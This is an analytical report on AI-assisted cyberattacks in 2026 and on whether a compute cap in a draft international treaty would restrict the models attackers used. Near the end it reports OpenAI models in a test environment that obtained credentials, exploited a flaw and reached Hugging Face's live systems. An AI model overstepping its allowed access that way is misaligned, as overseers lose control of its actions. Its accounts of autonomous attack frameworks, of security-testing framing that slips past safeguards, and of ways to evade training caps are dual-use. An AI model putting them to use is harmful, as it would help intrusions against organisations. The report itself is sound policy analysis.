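In June 2026 researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' own logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers had stolen employee data from a Thai government system and exposed credentials and code from an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints. They also attacked financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia, and companies in Taiwan, including a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms firm. Against the United States, they had so far carried out only reconnaissance. Their methods were consistent with those of hackers based in China.

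The attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to think through ways around defences, rework attack code and make phishing pages. These tasks look more like the help Claude gave the group targeting Vietnam than the work it did for GTG-1002, although SC Media calls the attacks "automated". The attackers also had custom malware and a control system that researchers hadn't documented before, so they had capable developers of their own.

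Logs from attackers' servers can record activity outside any one company's product, which the developers' reports miss. Stolen files on a server also show that an intrusion succeeded, without relying on the model's output. But the logs omit anything the operators did on other machines, and careful groups are less likely to leave a server open, so the servers that are found probably over-represent careless attackers.

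Logs can also show large differences between attackers. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, examined three exposed server environments that hackers had used against Japanese organisations. On the first, a free framework called CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents and covered every stage, from scanning to a final report. In a short period in October 2026, it tested for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, which does not mean that it broke into them. It wrote up each one in the same format, which is how TrendAI could tell that a platform had produced the reports rather than a person.

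A person led the 24-day second operation and used a language model to plan and build tools faster. One break-in succeeded because a server still had its default password. The third attacker, an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October, used AI only to develop tools and scripts. The three attackers were active in the same year but gave AI very different shares of the work, so GTG-1002's share of 80 to 90 percent doesn't represent AI-assisted hacking in general.

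VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in sixteen days and reached 48 systems. That is about four operations a day, far more than one person could carefully run by hand, which supports Anthropic's claim that AI multiplies an operator's reach. The results are harder to judge because "reaching" a system could mean anything from finding a way in to taking it over.

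VULONE, Hunt.io and TrendAI sell security products or services, so they gain when people worry about attacks. But they don't need to persuade anyone that a particular AI model is powerful.

### ARTEX

GTG-1002 had to build its own attack framework, but attackers can now download one called ARTEX. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, reports that ARTEX was released in July 2026 and was being used in attacks by August. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the framework's agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further human involvement. The alert calls them "SI agents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. ARTEX does not include a model, so users connect it to one.

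The FBI says that ARTEX automates intrusions from reconnaissance to data theft, and that some attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. This makes the one to four hours that Anthropic reported for similar work in 2025 more believable.

The harm is also better documented than in the September 2025 campaign. Attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers. This gave them access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers, though they may have taken data from far fewer.

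The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex intrusions. That makes Anthropic's 2025 warning about less experienced groups more credible, but the alert doesn't show how skilled the people behind the Korean or ConnectWise attacks were.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm Censys had found over 1,600 ARTEX consoles, or control panels, exposed on the internet by early November. More consoles probably sit behind firewalls. But the developer intended the tool for authorised security testing, so some of the 1,600 may belong to people who never attacked anyone. The developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available.

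Much of the alert draws on work by private companies, so it isn't fully independent of their reports. Greig reports that Microsoft found Chinese state-backed hackers had used ARTEX in the ConnectWise attack. Pavithran describes Microsoft's finding more cautiously in *US agency breaches raise alarm*, saying that a "China-aligned" group that targeted hundreds of organisations worldwide had used ARTEX. Amazon found several China-linked groups using ARTEX, and its security chief, CJ Moses, concluded that such frameworks had moved from experiments to sustained operations with "minimal human intervention".

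On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools, calling ARTEX one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". It said that campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure had been running since at least October. The FBI named no victims but listed 102 network addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Defenders can check these against their own records, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's 2025 report. However, cloud companies reassign addresses, so some will soon point to innocent users.

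### The reported breaches at US agencies

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers using an AI tool were probably behind several recent breaches of US government networks. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that US officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse publicly available information. The hackers had also recently compromised the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a crime database, probably with the AI tool ARTEX.

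Officials were confident about who broke into the CIA system, but it is less clear what tool the hackers used there. Pavithran connects ARTEX with the suspected intrusions at the FBI database and the Agriculture Department, and treats the CIA breach as a separate matter from earlier reporting. Some coverage lost these distinctions. Constantin's (2026) headline, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, states as fact what AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes as a suspicion.

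The FBI's November alert doesn't mention these breaches. That is weak evidence against the press reports, because the FBI issued the alert three weeks earlier and may not have wanted to discuss an open investigation, especially one into its own systems. The CIA declined to comment, and the FBI didn't immediately respond to reporters. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the allegations as "politically motivated disinformation". As in 2025, China's denial is weak evidence for or against the allegations.

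Investigators could plausibly have recognised the tool. According to the FBI's December notice, "artex" can appear in an attacker's file names and in the labels the attacker's software sends to servers. But anyone can download ARTEX, so finding it in a network is no evidence that the intruder was Chinese. The officials must have had some other reason to blame China, and they haven't published it.

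The damage is uncertain too. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information and that the agency had resolved it. Investigators haven't established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive from the other systems. If the account is accurate, hackers using a free framework broke into agencies of a government that, according to Anthropic, GTG-1002 did not breach. For now, the South Korean thefts are firmer evidence of what such tools can do.

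An earlier case makes the reports somewhat easier to believe. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used an AI-assisted method to take full control of 25 servers and also breached a network affiliated with the US government. The term "AI-assisted" does not specify how much of the work a person did.

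### An attack with no human in the loop

On 16 November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on "exploit_agent", a system found on another exposed server. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) explains that the system continually compares the code of popular web software before and after each security update. When a change appears to fix a flaw, the system writes code to exploit that flaw and runs it automatically. Sites that haven't installed the update are still vulnerable. The server also contained data taken from victims, many of them apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a government.

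Google called this a first. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, quotes the company's claim that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop. That claim covers only finding a way in and using it, but Otto's article goes further and describes an attack in which no human took part at any stage. The server held scripts for later stages, such as exploring a network and guessing passwords, but their presence doesn't show whether AI or a person ran them.

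*Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports that analysts put the threat at "Stage 5" on Google's own scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is involved. Somebody also had to set up exploit_agent and give it access to models. Google used the same announcement to promote its own AI defence products, and it had declared turning points before. In November 2025 it wrote of "a new operational phase of AI abuse", and in May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described a transition to "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers.

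Even so, Google's claim helps show how autonomous the September 2025 campaign was. GTG-1002's operators approved each exploit before Claude used it to break in, whereas exploit_agent needed no approval. If Google is right that nobody had automated this step before, GTG-1002 wasn't fully autonomous. This is consistent with Anthropic's own account and contradicts only the retellings in which Claude ran the whole campaign.

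Google's earlier statements are consistent with this. Its threat intelligence chief, Sandra Joyce, said in April 2026 that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Riley reports that in September Google still hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

Anthropic's report is harder to reconcile with Google's dates for the less ambitious kind of automation, in which agents do the work and people supervise. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident response unit Mandiant, says that in 2026 attackers shifted from asking chatbots for help to having agents run attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) recalls that in September 2026 the more advanced attackers were only "beginning to transition" to agents. Anthropic says GTG-1002 had made that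 transition a year earlier.

Google may not have seen the campaign, since it has no access to Claude's logs and Mandiant investigates only some break-ins. Google's dates are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was wrong, but they add support for the view that GTG-1002 was well ahead of what most attackers were doing in 2025.

### Which models attackers used in 2026

| Evidence | Models | What the AI did |
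|---|---|---|
| Hunt.io's 13 servers | Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Planned ways around defences, reworked attack code, made phishing pages |
| Attackers' copies of ARTEX | Mostly DeepSeek Flash models | Most stages, once a person had set the goal |
| TrendAI's three server environments | Unknown | Ranged from writing tools to running every stage |
| The exploit_agent server | Several frontier models and locally hosted ones | Found flaws, wrote attack code and ran it |

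ARTEX works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, but the copies that attackers controlled mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to their good balance of abilities, low cost, and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing. It doesn't say what share of attacks used each model.

These choices help explain why GTG-1002 risked using a monitored American service. Logan Graham's explanation was that American models were better. In 2026 many attackers chose cheaper models, which suggests that a good framework had made a less advanced model sufficient for their purposes. Quality may still matter more for difficult targets, and the Hunt.io attackers used Claude Code, an American product, alongside a Chinese model. But users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so finding it on a server doesn't prove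 that a Claude model was used.

The DeepSeek finding also makes the 2026 evidence more relevant to 2025. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was no better at hacking than the best models on sale in late 2025, so at least some attackers in 2026 were using a model no more capable than the ones available then. These attackers had better frameworks than anyone could download in late 2025, but newer models can't entirely explain their success. How much compute went into DeepSeek's models matters a great deal for a training cap.

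Attackers don't always pay for the models they use. Greig reports that Amazon found groups stealing access keys to AI services and using them to run agents that searched for more keys. The second attacker TrendAI studied also targeted AI services to get cheap computing capacity. Which model such groups use may depend partly on whose keys they have stolen. The exploit_agent server was also connected to locally hosted models, and no developer can cut off a model that attackers run on their own machines.

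### The 2025 doubts a year later

Security specialists raised several doubts in 2025, and the one about whether this kind of automation works has weakened the most. Dan Tentler asked why attackers were getting results from AI that nobody else could. By late 2026 criminals and state hackers were getting such results with a free download, and the FBI, Amazon and several security companies had described them. Ars Technica questioned how useful automation is when only a few of 30 attempts succeed, which also looks less serious now that one operator can make 66 attempts in sixteen days.

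The work of building a framework matters less as well. In 2025 Klein called it the hardest part. CyberInsider reports that in 2026 a criminal built and launched a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, using a framework of several agents. Take the earlier comparison of one operator with a ten-person team. With an invented 600 hours of building, the human share of the labour was 38 percent. With six hours it is

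(120 + 6) ÷ (120 + 6 + 1,200) ≈ 9.5 percent

Stealing credentials in bulk is simpler than months of espionage, so a spy agency would probably need longer than six hours. But for an attacker who starts from ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, most of the work is already done.

AI still produces a lot of useless output. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the vendor fixing two flaws in the PHP programming language on 21 October. According to Otto, most didn't work and AI had probably written them. Claude similarly produced worthless credentials in 2025. But Riley describes a campaign that began four days after two flaws in print-management software became public and hit hundreds of organisations, probably with AI-written exploits. The intruders gained full administrative control of one network within minutes.

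Kevin Beaumont's point that the attackers weren't inventing anything new still holds for most of these cases. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said the attacks in its November report used no "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale. TrendAI wrote that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", except that attackers can now try thousands at once. Otto reports that attacks on flaws unknown to vendors rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but those figures don't show how many of the flaws AI found.

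Some state hackers were also still doing well with ordinary tools and no AI agents. On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries published the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint advisory about hackers who steal data from organisations worldwide. Its summary describes conventional scanners, networks of hijacked devices and manual work, and does not mention AI. The eight flaws it lists date from 2014 to 2023. Nobody has published a direct comparison of attacks with and without AI agents against similar targets, so how much the agents help is still unknown.

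Beaumont was partly right to expect that security products would catch the attackers. The FBI found that ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic, and in some intrusions protective software blocked its attempts to move to the most important servers. Google's analysts also think that unrestricted agents are easier to detect for now. But three hours leaves little time to respond to an alarm, especially when a company's security staff are off duty. The FBI now advises organisations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate machines automatically, and to have people review the response afterwards.

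People also still set the attacks' goals. ARTEX starts from an objective that its operator writes, much as GTG-1002's framework started from a list of targets. Human approval of the steps that follow has become optional, which weakens one reassurance from 2025, when Katerina Mitrokotsa could describe the GTG-1002 operation as a hybrid because people supervised the important decisions. An operator who skips those reviews will get more errors and more noise, but can attack more organisations in the same working day.

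The 2026 cases don't answer the complaint that Anthropic published too little evidence about GTG-1002. They make the company's account more plausible, but they don't verify the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

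## Which of these models a training cap would permit

GTG-1002 used some version of Claude in 2025, and the attackers who ran ARTEX in 2026 mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. All of these models probably took more than that, so a cap that started early enough would have made training them illegal. But the draft treaty lets people keep using models that predate it, so a cap that started today would leave them all in use.

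### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft has three thresholds, and their effect depends on whether a developer is training a new model or changing one that predates the agreement.

| Compute of the training run | New model | Model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
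| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Before a monitored run, the developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. An international technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

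Two of the draft's definitions close loopholes. Chips work faster when they store numbers in fewer bits, and a developer might want to count each 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. The draft prevents this by using whichever count is higher. It also defines "post-training" more broadly than usual, as any training of a model that predates the agreement. Otherwise, a company could add almost 10^24 FLOP of ordinary pretraining to an existing model.

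The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explains the numbers in a separate post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A training run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI chose that limit as a cautious guess at how much compute is too little to produce superintelligence, and it doesn't consider today's frontier models dangerous in that sense yet. MIRI didn't set the limit by testing how well models hack, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the right limit for hacking.

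Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. Their own draft, however, would not make developers scrap any models.

### Legal thresholds

The compute thresholds in existing law are higher than the draft's, and none of them bans training. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the US set one of 10^26 in an order that has since been revoked. California adopted the 10^26 figure in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

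These laws also miss the models that ARTEX users preferred. Training DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a quarter of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

### How much compute the attackers' models took

DeepSeek publishes the two numbers that the 6ND rule needs. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro has 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion:

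V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The FBI's alert refers to the Flash family without specifying a version. DeepSeek released a newer version in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that it has 16 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Either version would exceed the draft's limit but be well below the EU's.

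The estimate of V4-Pro's compute covers only pretraining, and it is so close to 10^25 FLOP that the counting rules matter. Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, about 3 percent of the pretraining compute, would put the model over a threshold that includes all training compute, as the EU's does.

A larger model in the same family gives a rough estimate of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model the PROMPTSTEAL malware uses. Epoch AI estimates that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter version on the same amount of text, it took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, plus whatever the extra training on code required.

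Claude's training compute is much harder to determine. Anthropic has published no figure for any model it was selling in September 2025, so the available numbers are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated Sonnet 3.5's compute from its test scores. It plotted how scores rise with compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would produce Sonnet 3.5's scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

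Epoch AI based its estimate for Sonnet 3.7 on Anthropic's comments about cost. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and wouldn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI's estimates for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both of which it labels "speculative", rest mainly on guesses about how much bigger those models were than earlier ones.

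| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | Good, from published figures |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | At least 3.5 × 10^24 | Rough, from a larger sibling |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 | Good, from published figures |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Good, from published figures |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low, from test scores |
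| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26) | Low, from cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Speculative |

Although these estimates are rough, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would very likely have ruled out Sonnet 3.7. The estimate for that model would have to be 34 times too high for it to fit under the cap, and no error in Epoch AI's checks came close to that. A 10^25 cap would probably have ruled it out too, but this is less certain because the low end of its estimated range is barely above 10^25. A 10^26 cap would have permitted Sonnet 3.7 and probably Sonnet 4, but perhaps not Opus 4, so whether it would have affected GTG-1002 depends on which Claude model the group used.

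### Cap level and start date

The next table combines the three levels with two start dates, one before developers trained any of the 2025 models and one in December 2026. In both columns, people may keep using older models, as the draft allows.

| Cap | Started before the 2025 models | Started in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Only models from 2024 and earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder; no 2025 Sonnet or Opus and no DeepSeek-V4 | Every model in this report's cases |
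| 10^25 FLOP | The 2024 models and V4-Flash; V4-Pro only if post-training doesn't count; probably no 2025 Sonnet or Opus | The same |
| 10^26 FLOP | The 2024 models, all the DeepSeek-V4 models, Sonnet 3.7 and probably Sonnet 4; Opus 4 doubtful | The same |

The middle column makes the effects of an early cap look somewhat more clear-cut than they would have been. It shows whether each developer could have trained the same model in the same way, but a company limited to 10^24 FLOP would have trained the best model it could within that limit. DeepSeek also might not have managed to train V4-Flash on 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP if other companies had stopped training large models and publishing methods two years earlier.

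A cap with an early start would also have left attackers with usable models. In the tests on simulated company networks, models of Sonnet 3.5's generation failed on their own but mostly succeeded with a purpose-built toolkit. Still, an early cap at 10^24 would have ruled out the models that GTG-1002 most likely used and the ones that ARTEX users preferred. The cap's level would therefore have mattered with an early start, but in the right-hand column it makes no difference to the models that attackers have already used.

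### Why the exemption matters more than the number

Scher and colleagues exempt existing models for a practical reason, not because they consider them all harmless. Developers have already published the weights of many of them, so it "is not feasible to prevent people from using them". DeepSeek offers both V4 models for download and released V4-Pro under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Governments could order websites to take the files down, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

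The draft's chip controls wouldn't stop an attacker from running those copies either. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in total. DeepSeek stores most of them in 4 bits (half a byte) each, so the model takes up roughly 150 gigabytes. V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up a little over 800. The draft permits unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run either model.

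Closed models are different because their developers still hold the only official copies. Governments could require Anthropic or OpenAI to withdraw a particular model, but the draft does not require this. GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, would therefore stay in use under a cap that started now. OpenAI could at least keep monitoring its users and banning accounts.

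To remove the danger from existing models, a treaty would have to control how people run them. Scher and colleagues agree that if a model already exists that can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control both inference and training, which would take "more invasive measures". They also think verifying that nobody is using an existing model for something dangerous is much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one. They were writing about superintelligence, but the same logic applies to hacking on a smaller scale.

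Delay is therefore more harmful than a generous threshold. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal, and over a year has passed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones on general ability. If that lag holds, then with every few months of negotiation, more abilities will spread from closed models, which a company can withdraw, to downloadable models, which nobody can.

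### Further training of an exempt model

The draft does limit how far people can improve the models they keep. It limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which is 4 percent of the compute used to pretrain V4-Flash. Fine-tuning typically took about 1 percent of pretraining compute in 2024, so ordinary fine-tuning of V4-Flash would stay well under the limit. The limit would mainly stop another large round of training, such as the heavy reinforcement learning that developers now use to turn a base model into a good agent.

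Attackers may need far less than that. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that Princeton University researchers improved a hacking agent within a budget of 8 hours on one H100 chip. Without outside help, they raised its score on InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, by more than 40 percent relative to the starting score. Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because the agent can easily check whether an attempt worked and learn from the ones that did.

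At the chip's full rated speed, the most that this budget could buy is

8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The draft's post-training limit is about 3,500 times larger. Even the monitoring threshold is 350 times larger, so nobody would have to declare such an experiment. The comparison favors the cap, since an attacker can use part of such a budget to run the agent repeatedly, which isn't training and wouldn't count.

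The 40 percent is a relative improvement, such as going from solving 50 puzzles in a hundred to solving 70. The puzzles also test single skills rather than a whole intrusion, and a stronger model that already solves most of them would have less room to improve. The experiment is good evidence that small budgets can improve an attacker's agent, but weak evidence of how much they would improve V4-Flash's performance on a company's network.

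A group could also break the post-training limit slowly. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed would need about five months to reach 10^23 FLOP. If the group waited a few months longer, it could exceed the limit on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

### Distillation

Compute counts can also understate what went into a model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers produced by a strong "teacher" model. The student's training run may be tiny, but the student benefits from the compute used to develop the teacher, which the student's total does not include.

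Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a good example. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, into several smaller Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3 percent on MATH, a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3 percent. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1 percent against 71.5. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens can be enough for this kind of distillation. For a 32-billion-parameter student, that comes to

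6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the draft's monitoring threshold. The figure leaves out the pretraining of the Qwen model that the student started from, but the draft would exempt that model too.

The EU's rules partly correct for this by counting the compute used to generate training examples, but that adds little. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and R1 has 37 billion of them, so generating 4 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what it took to train R1. An accurate total would also include some share of the teacher's own training compute, but there is no obvious way to choose that share when one teacher has many students.

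Distillation has limits that matter for a cap. Smaller students perform worse, and the smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8 percent on GPQA. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched its broad abilities, and it suspects that distilled models often do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work. It also guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces compute several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of tasks. The reduction can be much larger for one narrow skill, and hacking is narrower than the full range of tasks a chatbot handles.

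A student model also rarely becomes much more capable than its teacher, so under a cap, distillation would mostly spread abilities that exempt models already have to smaller models that are easier to run and hide. Companies could slow this by restricting access to their best models, but they can't restrict access to a teacher that is already available to download.

### How long the number holds

As training methods improve, more ability fits under the same limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r every year, a model that took C FLOP will fit under a limit L after

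log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(r) years

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a model as capable as V4-Flash, which took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, could be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP after about 10 months of such gains. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the estimate for the 2024 and early 2025 Sonnets, it would take a little over three years.

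Most newer estimates are higher. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models up to 2023, although *The Price of Progress* (2025) got about the same answer from the falling prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits many benchmarks onto one scale and estimates about six times, but its results for separate families of models range from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times in recent data, but forecasts about 20 times for the following year.

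| Yearly gain | Time for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to fit under 10^24 | Time for 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 3.1 years |
| 6 times | 6 months | 1.9 years |
| 10 times | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| 20 times | 4 months | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's highest figure is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute, and it includes post-training. That is the right measure for a cap meant to keep 2025's hacking abilities from attackers. But catch-up is fast partly because developers can copy better models, and its trend lines are based on few data points.

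According to DeepSeek, the base version of V4.1-Flash is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro. That is a 2.3-fold reduction in about five months, or roughly sevenfold a year. One pair of models from one company is weak evidence of a trend, and DeepSeek chose the tests, but the result suggests that the pace is faster than threefold a year.

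If the gain is really tenfold, developers could now train a model as capable as V4-Flash or Sonnet 3.7 with less than 10^24 FLOP. Testing the hacking ability of a recent model trained with less than that would provide better evidence than any of these trends.

A cap might itself slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs at small scale and found total gains of about 8 times, where the earlier study had estimated 22,000 times over a decade. Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains a larger advantage over its predecessor as developers use more compute. If a cap stops them from using more, that part of the gain stops growing. Epoch AI calculates that the experiments imply gains of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, V4-Flash would take about 14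 months to fit under the limit. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this estimate is a long extrapolation.

The draft agreement also aims to slow the drift by restricting research into training methods that save compute or make general models more capable. Inspectors would check monitored runs for new techniques. If the restrictions worked, the table above would greatly overstate the drift. However, Epoch AI suspects that better data has contributed more than better algorithms, so the restrictions would also have to cover how developers select and generate data, which the draft's definition of training methods does.

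Enforcing this would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could plausibly track, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Nobody would check which techniques were used in training runs below 10^22 FLOP. The definition also excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, and therefore much of the work of building an attack framework.

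Data from 2026 suggest that progress has sped up, though they don't show why. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and compute all at once. If gw is right, a cap would have prevented some of the acceleration. But if efficiency explains most of it, even the faster rates in the table may soon be out of date.

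The agreement's technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, at once in an emergency and with American and Chinese consent after 30 days. To hold ability constant, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 10^22 FLOP in four years if the yearly gain is threefold, or in two years if it is tenfold. MIRI chose 10^22 as a level that hobbyists wouldn't cross by accident, so a ban starting there would begin to affect ordinary users.

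In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) found a similar conflict in the compute needed to run models. Puri simulated campaigns of phishing, voice cloning and disinformation using models with under 30 billion parameters. Ten ageing V100 chips were enough for any of the campaigns, while everyday work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system needed more compute. These campaigns are much simpler than breaking into a network, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But if hacking agents become that small, no compute limit could stop them without also stopping a lot of harmless work.

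## Arguments for and against a cap drawn from the campaigns

MIRI wants a cap but doesn't base its case on hacking, and Anthropic, which reported the best-known hacking campaign, opposes a halt to AI development. Most arguments that connect the campaigns to a cap are therefore reconstructed from premises that people put forward for other reasons.

### The campaigns as a warning

One reconstructed argument takes 2025 as a warning that hacking ability arrives before the defences against it:

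1. Attackers got useful abilities from AI before most organisations could defend against them.
2. More capable models will give attackers worse abilities, and defences will be late again.
3. A cap would delay those models for long enough to let defences catch up.
4. Governments should therefore impose a cap.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), comes close to the first two premises in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he says he wants AI to improve more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His example is an accident at OpenAI, not the campaign his own company reported. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face. Amodei worries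 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei rejects the conclusion, though. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

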